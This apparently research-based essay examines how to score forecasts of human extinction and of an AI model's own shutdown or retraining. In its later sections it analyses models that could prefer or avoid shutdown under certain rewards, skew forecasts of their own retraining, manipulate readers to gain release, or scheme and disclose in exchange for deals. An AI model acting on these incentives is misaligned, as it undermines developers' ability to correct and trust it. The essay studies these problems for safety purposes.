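where f is the final forecast, "old" is the forecast she found and "new" is the one she entered. A forecaster who moves the market from 10% to 31% earns 0.29 if it ends at 40%, and loses 0.13 if it ends at 10%.

Paying forecasters only for improving on the current forecast discourages lazy agreement. If everyone repeats that forecast, nobody earns anything, whereas honest forecasters expect to make money.

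It also reduces the pull towards the common starting point. The forecaster who believed 31% expected a colleague with one piece of evidence to say 13.5%. She would expect someone who had seen ten independent pieces to say about 29%. If that person also saw her honest report and believed it, she would expect them to say 31%, her own estimate.

However, if later people can see her report, she might exaggerate it to pull the final forecast towards certainty, because agreement on a confident forecast pays more than agreement on a hesitant one. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by having enough people follow each scored forecaster for their evidence to outweigh any exaggeration. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, provided that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to financial risk and start from the same beliefs. Each person's evidence must also be independent of everyone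 else's given the true outcome, and must be neither too weak nor too strong.

The number of people required depends heavily on how much each one knows. Suppose the organiser wants to guarantee that every forecaster's belief is within one percentage point of what she expects the final forecast to be. If each person's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, the formula requires 21 later forecasters. At 55%, it requires 461. Forecasters of extinction mostly read the same reports and argue about the same theories, so their evidence is probably weak and far from independent.

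A campaigner might also push the forecast up or down to influence the public. Because no event resolves the market, traders who move the forecast back make money only if later traders agree with them. Srinivasan and colleagues have proved their results mathematically and name experiments with real forecasters as the most important next step.

### Asking the survivors

Some Manifold markets also rely on a future panel, which is to decide in 2100 what level of risk it was right to assign in 2023 or 2024. Unlike the 2040 panel's answer, this judgment about the past can cover everything people at the time had reason to fear.

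Like an ordinary extinction market, these markets pay only if people survive. But a pessimist can now profit in a world that survived, for example if she buys at 10% and the panel decides that 30% was right. She therefore has a reason to bet on her view of the danger, though not necessarily at the probability she believes.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 2% or 40%, so that her overall probability of extinction is 21%. Suppose also that the panel will somehow discover which it was and report it perfectly. A world with a 2% risk is more likely to reach 2100 and pay her than a world with a 40% risk. Weighted by survival, the verdict she expects is

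(0.98 × 2% + 0.60 × 40%) / (0.98 + 0.60) = 16.4%,

and she should pay no more than that. In general, the price falls short of her belief by the variance of her estimate divided by her probability of survival. The shortfall is zero if she is sure what the risk is, even if she is sure that it is 90%. That is a large improvement on an extinction share.

A real panel would not know the true risk, and all its members would have survived. In principle, they could ignore their survival when judging the risk in 2023 if they understood the dangers of AI as well as a Russian roulette player understands his revolver. A player who survives one round with one bullet in six chambers can still correctly say that his risk was one in six. Without that understanding, the panel might reasonably treat survival as evidence that the danger had been small. It might also go further than the evidence justifies, since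 people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was.

This is possible because the question is about what risk was "right". If the panel has to judge the evidence that people had in 2023, its own survival should make no difference. If it has to judge how dangerous the world was, survival is relevant, but a trader still has to guess how much weight the panel will give it. Someone who believes the risk is 21% and expects the survivors to say 5% should sell at any price above 5%. After more than sixty years of study, historians still disagree about how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war.

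## Whether skill on resolved questions carries over

Self-resolving markets and panels of survivors both try to base payment on something other than extinction. A simpler approach is to pay nothing for the extinction forecast and trust the answer of people who have been accurate about elections, prices and wars, or of an AI model trained on questions like these. A forecaster who earns the same whatever she says has no financial reason to report zero, but she also has none to work hard, so the approach depends on whether her skill carries over to extinction.

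Over short periods, past accuracy is a good guide to future accuracy. A tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015 identified people and methods that did much better than the baselines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to forecast advanced AI, cites this result but treats whether track records carry over to distant questions as an open problem. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

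### Short-run accuracy in the tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers the best evidence from human forecasters, because the same people forecast both near-term events and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

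Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants had some skill. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

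The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The scores are therefore a poor guide to who is right about extinction. A person who always expects nothing dramatic to happen will usually score well over three years, and will make the same forecast for the rest of the century whether or not it is correct.

The largest errors were about AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

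| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong, and the tournament's AI experts also thought extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did. Their better record is limited evidence that they are right about extinction too, because the four results all reflect one surprise, that language models improved quickly, and so count for less than four independent successes. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were further off than the superforecasters. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost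 $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect their own field to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Even an expert who correctly predicts how fast AI improves could be wrong about whether it will kill people.

The Institute also sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader who trusted only the most accurate participants would therefore have no clear reason to become more or less worried.

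That doesn't prove skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only a fifth of the variation in scores reflected skill and the rest were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and extinction forecasts would appear as about 0.13, and a study of 169 people would miss it more than half the time. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

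Even a long record of short-term forecasts is weak evidence of how well someone estimates small risks that add up. A catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of happening each month has a 59% chance of happening within 75 years. A forecaster who reports zero each month instead of 0.1% raises her expected quadratic penalty by only a millionth per forecast. A few dozen questions could never reveal that mistake, so two people with equally good records can give very different probabilities of a catastrophe over those 75 years.

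### The questions that AI forecasters learn from

AI models can answer thousands of questions, so luck affects their scores less, and they now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on a Metaculus benchmark. These contests score only questions whose answers somebody can look up.

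In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions about events that would resolve within days or weeks, discarding any question whose answer they couldn't establish with high confidence. On 293 Metaculus questions that people had written independently, the model's average quadratic penalty fell from 0.247 before training to 0.179 after. Its skill therefore carried over from one set of short-term questions to another.

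*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how strict the selection of questions can be. Its system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Each question it kept had to receive the top rating for whether a program could resolve it, and its answer had to arrive within about three months. Of those kept, 436 resolved as yes and 1,058 as no. A person who checked 100 of them found one that had no answer because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The shutdown is a very mild example of an event that removes the evidence needed to score a forecast.

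### What missing outcomes do in training

Suppose 1,000 civilizations each ask whether they will die out within a century. 200 die out, and only the other 800 leave records. A model trained on every available record is trained on 800 questions, all with the answer no. If the model can't tell the civilizations apart, its best forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule is the share of yes answers in its training data, which is zero, although the true share is 20%.

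Inverse weighting cannot repair this, because it only changes how much existing cases count, and none of them is an extinction. If the developers added 200 invented extinctions, the model would learn to forecast 20%, and if they added eight, it would learn to forecast 1%, so its forecast would only reproduce their own.

A scorer might instead count every missing answer as a no. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, analyse this shortcut for AI agents that forecast whether they will complete a task. Some agents reach a step limit before anyone learns whether they would have succeeded. If an agent would succeed on 60% of tasks but the limit cuts off a third of those successes, counting unfinished tasks as failures gives it the best expected score for reporting 40%, the chance that it succeeds within the limit. Nobody would be left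 to record an extinction, so the same shortcut would make zero the best forecast of extinction, whatever the actual risk.

Raghu and colleagues also give an exact correction, which replaces the missing outcome with the probability of success at the moment the agent stopped. They tested it by continuing tasks from that moment many times and counting the successes. The same test is impossible for human survival, because nobody can restart history from 2060 and count how often humanity survives. Like the medical methods, the correction assumes that stopping is unrelated to the outcome, which is untrue of extinction.

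Developers can avoid the pull towards zero by leaving extinction questions out of the training data. But then training doesn't correct the model's answers to those questions, and the answers depend on what it has learned from other subjects.

### Training on the news

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenForesight, the largest published attempt to teach forecasting from the news. One language model wrote up to three questions for each of about 248,000 articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. A second model removed questions that were ambiguous or gave away the answer, which left about 52,000.

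The researchers used these, together with 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, to train an 8-billion-parameter model. For each news question, the model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². On 302 later questions from different news outlets, the trained model scored better under this rule than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size.

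The model's calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two difficult exams. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it considers 70% likely turn out to be right. The model had trained on news but also became better at judging its uncertainty about chemistry, which is evidence that some of the skill is general.

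Calibration on exam questions is very different from the calibration needed to forecast extinction. A model gets many exam questions wrong, so researchers can quickly see whether its stated confidence is too high. They need far more data to tell whether events it calls 0.1% likely are actually 1% likely. A forecaster can also be well calibrated and know very little. For example, someone who gives every bank the average failure rate will be right on average without identifying any weak banks.

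Other results from the same project suggest that skill can fail to transfer even between much more similar kinds of questions. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on questions that ask for a name or place, it did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with questions that ask for a name or place. The model improved on both kinds only when it was trained on both. If practice at naming the next prime minister doesn't help a model predict whether a particular candidate will win, we can't assume that it helps with predicting human extinction.

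They also found, on a small scale, the kind of answer that extinction questions encourage. Under the scoring rule above, a model that reports a probability of zero scores zero whatever answer it gives, so it avoids any loss. When this was the only reward, the trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. The bonus requires someone to check the answer, so it is not available for extinction.

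Drawing questions from the news also creates a selection effect, because every training question starts with an article published after the event. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news biases their questions. For most purposes, this means too much politics and too little science, but it also excludes any event that no journalist survives to report.

### Rewards for consistency

One training signal can be calculated without knowing the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that puts the Democrats and the Republicans at 60% each to win a presidential election. A trader could sell the model a share in each party for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out no more than $1, whoever won. Her guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, and anyone can calculate it years before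 the election.

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks of this sort, and several of them apply to extinction. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to an AI takeover by 2100 and a 20% probability to extinction if the takeover happens. To be consistent, it must assign 6% to both happening. If it assigns 1%, a developer can penalize it the same day. The payment ratio doesn't matter here, because the penalty doesn't depend on what happens.

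There is some evidence that consistent models are also more accurate. Models' results on the check in the takeover example had a correlation of 0.92 with their accuracy when both were measured on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.71 when both were measured on questions written from news articles. As the researchers say, this is partly because better models do better at everything. Other checks were much less informative. On the news questions, models whose probabilities for an event and its opposite came closest to adding up to 100% were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

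Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that people can compare long-range forecasters without waiting for outcomes. Chandak and colleagues ran these checks on their news-trained model, which had trained only on outcomes, with no reward for consistency. They report in the main text that inconsistency fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results in their appendix average 15% and 4%. The smaller figures are safer to use. The model improved on most checks but became 46% worse, on the first measure, at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

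Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, rewarded consistency directly. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For each question, they generated related ones, such as the opposite event or a stronger version of the same event, and trained a second model to read the whole group and revise the forecasts. About a third of the training signal came from accuracy on the original questions, a third from consistency across the group, and a third from staying close to the first forecasts. They did not supply outcomes for the generated questions.

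The revised forecasts had a 9.3% lower quadratic penalty, and the three kinds of inconsistency the researchers measured fell by 82% to 90%. This is encouraging because questions without known answers contributed to the training. But every group also contained an original question with a known answer, so the experiment doesn't show what consistency alone would achieve.

### How a consistent forecaster can be wrong

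A consistency check can reveal that a set of forecasts contains an error, but not which forecast is wrong. Yuan and colleagues imagine a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one number must be wrong, since anyone who wins by five points has also won by one. Changing both to 45% makes them consistent, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change made it wrong.

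In practice, making forecasts more consistent has not always made them more accurate. One of the comparison methods Yuan and colleagues tested produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were 4% less accurate than the inconsistent originals. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular consistency checks, the forecasts passed those checks more often but did not reliably become more accurate. They point out that a model could pass several checks by answering 50% to every question, and warn that training models on consistency might improve their consistency scores without improving their forecasts.

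For extinction, a model can do this by answering zero. All three forecasters below are perfectly consistent:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover by 2100 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Extinction if there is a takeover | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Takeover and extinction | 0% | 6% | 27% |
| Takeover without extinction | 30% | 24% | 3% |

Asking the first forecaster more questions won't reveal an inconsistency if she gives zero probability to every version of extinction, including extinction by 2050 and extinction from a pandemic, and 100% to survival. Training a model on resolved questions as well as on consistency may even make it more likely to give these answers, because every extinction question that resolves has the answer no.

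Consistency can still put an upper limit on the risk. Extinction caused by an AI takeover can't be more likely than the takeover itself, or than any condition the takeover requires. So if a model forecasts those conditions accurately, its forecast of extinction from a takeover should be no higher than its forecast for any of them. A lower limit is much harder to find, because it would need an event that makes extinction certain, and nobody could score forecasts of that event either.

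### Tests with hidden disasters

Better evidence would come from rare disasters whose outcomes a researcher knows and the forecaster does not. Bank failures would be a reasonable start, because there are many banks and few fail. The researcher could train three copies of a model on the same general questions. The first would also train on questions about whether banks failed, with every outcome included. The second would train on no bank questions, and the third only on questions about banks that survived, just as humanity can only learn from extinction questions that resolved in its survival.

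All three copies would then estimate the probability that each of 5,000 banks will fail in the coming year. Suppose 100 of them (2%) fail. If the second copy's forecasts average about 2% and it gives higher probabilities to the banks that failed, its skill has carried over to a danger on which it was never scored. If its forecasts average 0.2%, its skill hasn't carried over, even if it forecasts elections well. The third copy's results would show how much harm training only on survivors does. The test should cover several years, since banks tend to fail together.

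Researchers would have to stop the answers from leaking. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made their model worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in many studies using past events, the researchers acknowledge similar problems. Forecasting whether existing banks will fail avoids this, but a model trained on text about finance will still have learned roughly how often banks fail, and there is no such rate for it to learn for human extinction.

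A simulation could remove that advantage. A researcher would run thousands of simulated societies, some of which end in disaster, and keep all the records. The model would see only the societies that survived, including their near misses and the rules that govern them. The researcher could then compare its forecasts with the true rate of collapse, which nobody inside a collapsed society could have recorded. If models did well across many different simulations, that would be the best evidence yet that a forecaster can estimate a risk without seeing it happen. But people who disagree about how an AI takeover would unfold would also disagree about which rules the simulations should use.

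## Questions about a model's own shutdown or retraining

A developer that shuts down an AI model can still score the model's forecast of the shutdown, whereas nobody could score a forecast after human extinction. But the model may no longer be in training by the time its forecast is scored, in which case the score can't be used to update it.

The effect on the forecast depends on whether the model plans for reward. Training makes answers that scored well more likely, and it can do so even if the model does not aim for a high score. A model that plans for reward predicts which answer will score best and gives it. These two processes can produce different forecasts in the same situation, and it is unclear how far today's models plan for reward.

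### When the score comes too late

Suppose a developer asks a model every morning whether its training run will end that day, and the run lasts 60 days. The answer is no on the first 59 days, and the training program updates the model each time. On the last day the answer is yes, but no update follows. Every update therefore pushes the forecast towards zero, although the run ended on one day in 60.

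The developer can fix this in its next model because it still has the question from the sixtieth day. A new model trained on the complete records of many earlier runs can learn how often runs end, but no such records exist for extinction.

A model that plans for reward might not report zero even in the first run. The developer can still record the last score, so a model that aims for high recorded scores would answer honestly, while one that aims only for high scores that change its parameters would report zero. Training does little to favor either aim, because every score recorded before the last day also changes the parameters.

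Unlike shutdown, retraining leaves a model for the score to adjust. Suppose a model forecasts on the 1st whether the developer will retrain it by the 15th, and the developer does. The score then adjusts a model whose parameters have already changed. If the developer gives the score the same weight as it would have without the retraining, honest forecasts do best. But a training program may discard forecasts from versions that have since changed a lot. If it discards half the forecasts that were followed by retraining and keeps all the others, training pushes a model that believes retraining is 20% likely towards reporting 11%.

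A model that plans for reward might treat its retrained successor as a different model and ignore the successor's score. It would then forecast a zero chance of retraining, even if the developer weighted both outcomes equally. Training discourages this, because each time retraining follows a forecast of zero, the forecast gets the worst possible score and the successor becomes less likely to repeat it.

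Once a developer freezes a model's weights, later outcomes can't change them. If a question can only be resolved after the freeze, training does not favour any forecast, and the model's answer depends on what it has learned from other questions. A model that plans for reward also gains nothing from accuracy on such a question, so even a slight preference for pleasing or alarming the reader could determine its answer.

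Freezing a model's weights while a question is still open can also bias its forecasts upwards. Suppose a developer asks in July whether it will announce a successor by the end of December, and freezes the weights on 1 October. If it announces one in August, the model receives the score before the freeze. If it never announces one, the question can't be scored until January, after the freeze. The model therefore receives scores only when the answer is yes, so its best report is 100%. The developer can avoid this by asking only about events up to the end of September.

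### Preferring to be shut down

The developer's treatment of missing scores may also affect the incentives of a model that can influence whether it is shut down. The simplest choice is to count missing scores as zero. Suppose a model would get 100 more questions if it kept running, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the score is minus the squared error, honest answers would score −0.16 on average, or −16 in total. Immediate shutdown would give the model a higher total of zero.

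If the developer adds 1 to every score, the model can expect 84 points if it keeps running and still gets zero if it is shut down. Its best answer to each question stays the same, because it receives the extra point whatever it says. But avoiding shutdown now raises its expected score instead of lowering it.

Adding 0.16 instead of 1 would make this model indifferent, but a model with easier questions would still gain by surviving, and one with harder questions would gain by being shut down. To choose the right number, the developer would have to know the model's own estimate of its score.

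*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run exactly. The paper defines death as receiving no further observations, and shows that the agent treats death like a state where every future reward is zero. If the agent knows its environment and all rewards are positive, it avoids any action certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward, which can turn positive rewards negative, normally has no effect on an agent's behaviour.

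"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, since an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. The paper also concedes that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

Another of their theorems shows that an agent that keeps surviving becomes ever more certain that it is safe, whatever the true risk. Suppose it starts out thinking that its daily risk of death is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. After surviving 30 days, it thinks there is only a 4% chance that the risk is 10%, even if it is. In this way, a model could underestimate its chance of being shut down even if it was never trained on the question.

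Some training methods give a model no direct reason to prefer either outcome. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had models write pairs of forecasts for the same question and trained them to prefer the one closer to the outcome. This made two 14-billion-parameter models 7% to 10% more accurate. Adding 1 to every score wouldn't change which forecast was closer, and a question without an outcome would produce no training pair.

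The constant matters when a model's actions determine whether it is scored later. For example, a developer might train a model on long forecasting sessions that the model can end with a command. If every score is negative and missing scores count as zero, training will reinforce using that command, even if the model never thinks about reward. The news-trained model that answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence avoided losing points in a similar way.

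### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A model can also influence its future just by answering. If it says it will probably be retrained, the developer may take this as a sign of a fault and retrain it sooner. The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that forecasts have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

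Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasts that can affect the outcomes they predict. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people react to it. Suppose a report of 20% leads to a 20% chance of retraining, and each ten-point increase in the report raises that chance by two points. Then 20% is the only fixed point, and an honest model would report it.

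It is not the report that scores best. If r is the report and f is the chance of retraining after the developer has read it, the expected quadratic penalty is

f(1 − f) + (r − f)².

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it shrinks as f approaches zero or one. The second is the penalty for inaccuracy. The model can therefore lower its expected penalty by accepting a small error in its report if doing so makes its own future more predictable. Here its best report is 10%, which leads to an 18% chance of retraining and an expected penalty of 0.154, compared with 0.160 for the honest report.

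| Effect of adding ten points to the report | Best report | Actual chance of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Retraining becomes 1 point likelier | 16% | 19.6% |
| 2 points likelier | 10% | 18% |
| 3 points likelier | 0% | 14% |
| 5 points likelier | 0% | 10% |

The developer scores every forecast and applies every score, so missing scores do not cause these errors. A fairly modest influence is enough to make zero the best report.

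Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases of this kind. For yes-or-no questions, if the developer knows the maximum influence a forecast could have on the event, it can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as it likes. But that rule has to penalize mistakes near some probabilities vastly more than the same mistakes near others. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%. For questions with three or more outcomes, such as whether the developer will keep, retrain or retire a model, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

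In a simulation of 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes under the quadratic score, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. A forecaster would be about that far off after overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The cases were artificial, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

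Some questions have several fixed points, which are forecasts that match the chance of the event once they are published. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast is alarming. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The AI expects a smaller penalty at 10% or 90% than at 60%, because the outcome is more certain. The same could happen to a model whose customers leave when it forecasts its own retirement. A forecast of 90% could then help cause the retirement, even though a forecast of 10% would have been equally honest and would have kept the model in service.

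Chan (2022, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*) also found that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

A more practical remedy may be to change how the model learns. Oesterheld and colleagues consider training that treats the outcome of the last forecast as given and moves the next forecast towards it. In the example, when the model reports 10%, the chance is 18%. If it then reports 18%, the chance becomes 19.6%, and its reports soon settle near 20%. This training doesn't reward the model for making the outcome more predictable. Training that tries different reports and reinforces the highest-scoring one would, so the model could end up reporting 10% without any planning.

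### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the influence altogether. They were worried about an extremely capable question-answering system, or oracle, that might write answers designed to persuade people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The operators ask about something that a program can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
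2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether anybody will read the answer.
3. In most rounds, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer.
4. In the few remaining rounds, nobody ever reads the answer. A program waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can be rewarded only in rounds where nobody reads its answer, so it does best to predict what will happen if the answer goes unread. It has to answer before it knows which kind of round it is in, so the operators can read most of its answers.

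Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that fixed amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in the rounds where its predictions were hidden, but not in the rounds where people saw them.

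The design should work this way, but this limits how the answers can be used. If a developer reads that its model has a 20% chance of being retrained, that is the chance if the developer had never seen the forecast. The forecast is still useful as long as the developer remembers that its own reaction may change the chance. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second's answer.

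Hiding answers doesn't help when a shutdown would also stop the scoring. Suppose 1% of rounds are hidden, and a developer asks the oracle whether a budget cut will close the project. If the scoring program would survive the closure, a and b are both 0.01, and an honest answer is best. If the closure would also switch off the scoring program, a is zero and the best answer is zero, as it would be without hidden rounds.

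An automated scorer with its own power supply might keep running for a while after human extinction. An oracle that planned for reward and expected this would have some incentive to forecast extinction honestly, which a human forecaster lacks. Training could not teach the oracle to do so, because there has never been a human extinction to score. The developer would also have to convince the oracle that the scorer would keep running.

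This design discards a lot of feedback, since the oracle learns only from the hidden rounds. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that plans its answers inside a model of the world in which nobody reads them, so it never has to hide an answer from its real users. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of harmless answers. This makes it harder to manipulate readers through wording, but a one-word forecast of retirement could still bring the retirement about.

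### Promises to pay a model later

In 2025, several researchers proposed paying models for honest disclosure when their goals conflict with their developers' goals and they would normally hide it. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny and two co-authors suggest that a developer offer such a model a donation to a foundation that would look after the model's interests. In return, the model would reveal its goals, stop sabotaging its work and report security flaws it knew about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until the world was stable and people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its word.

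Humans can pay a model only if they are still in control when payment is due. Suppose a model thinks there is a 90% chance that AI systems will take over, whatever the model itself does, and a 50% chance that people would keep their promise if they remained in control. A promise of $1 million is then worth about $50,000 to it. The promise would be worth least to a model that expected a takeover, which would also know the most about the danger, or at least be the most worried. If the developer promised to pay for an accurate forecast of takeover, the payment ratio would be close to zero.

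Disclosure has one advantage over a forecast: it can change the outcome. If a model revealed its goals and people then took precautions that lowered the chance of a takeover from 90% to 60%, the same promise would be worth $200,000. Stastny and co-authors similarly say that the deal gives the model a stake in a future where humans are in control. They aim their proposal at models with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, because stronger models would want far more than anyone could credibly offer.

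Lukas Finnveden illustrates the difficulty in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*. If humanity offered an AI half of all future resources, there might be a 50% chance that people would keep the promise, and the AI might discount the offer by another half because it couldn't trust the evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of future resources to the AI, just enough to outweigh a 10% chance of seizing everything. Finnveden also roughly estimates that an ambitious scheme could reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.14 percentage points if a leading developer set aside 10% of its equity for such payments, though he advises against taking the numbers at face value.

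Paying immediately would avoid much of this problem, as in a prepaid bet. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours payments that a model can verify at once and that nobody can take back. It adds that a model expecting humans to lose control might focus more on how a later power could reward or punish it. Immediate payment suits a model that wants something soon, such as computing time, but Finnveden points out that models that care mainly about the near future are less likely to attempt a takeover.

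The developer also has to avoid paying for false confessions. If it pays a fixed sum to any model that reports a conflict between its goals and the developer's, even a model that assigns such a conflict a 1% probability does best by reporting one. The proposals therefore rely on evidence, such as a prompt that reliably makes other copies of the model misbehave.

Models have good reason to doubt any such offer, since researchers often test them with invented situations. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden cites an earlier experiment that resembled such an offer, in which a model confessed and the researchers did nothing in return. He proposes that companies choose a phrase, never lie to a model when the phrase is present, and stop outsiders from using it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops the idea into a policy a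 company could adopt. Finnveden would also have companies promise to compensate models that harm their own interests by helping people, up to some maximum.

### Storing retired models

A developer can't compensate a model it has deleted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences about future models, without promising to act on those preferences. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that this model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

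Anthropic's stated reasons are safety, research, some users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests. It says it is exploring ways for past models to pursue those interests, but does not promise to pay them for anything. Finnveden argues that companies should save the weights of any model they may owe compensation. *Model weight preservation* describes Anthropic's commitment as a small but important step towards making deals with AI systems.

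None of these sources discusses scores for forecasts, but storing a retired model's weights should help with those too. A developer could load the weights, apply the score for the model's forecast of its own retirement, and run the model again. If the model believes it has a 20% chance of being retired, and a 30% chance of ever being scored this way if it is, its best report rises from zero to 7%. The honest report of 20% would be best only if the developer applied late scores as reliably as ordinary ones.

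This assumes that a model that plans for reward cares about what happens to its stored copy. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* doubted that storage would reassure a model that wanted to finish a task, since "you can't get the coffee if you're preserved in a vault". A developer would also need more than the weights. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to store the full state of a running system where possible, and Finnveden would ideally keep the conversations as well. Without the conversations, the developer might not know which copy had earned the payment.

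thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitment but said that much more remained to be done, especially in finding practical ways to keep some form of access to older models. Anthropic's promise also ends if the company does. Even if another organisation then took over the weights, storage would help only with events that leave them in the hands of people who mean to pay. It could make a forecast of retirement worth scoring, but it would do almost nothing for a forecast of takeover.

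### Whether models can predict their own retraining

Honest answers are useful only if models have some information about their future. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how accurately models predict whether or when their developers will retrain or replace them. In the closest studies, researchers ask models how they behave now or how a given kind of training would change them.

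*Looking Inward* (2024) found some evidence that models have private knowledge of themselves. The researchers trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts. The first model predicted its own behaviour in new situations better than the second model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that even capable models make measurable mistakes about themselves.

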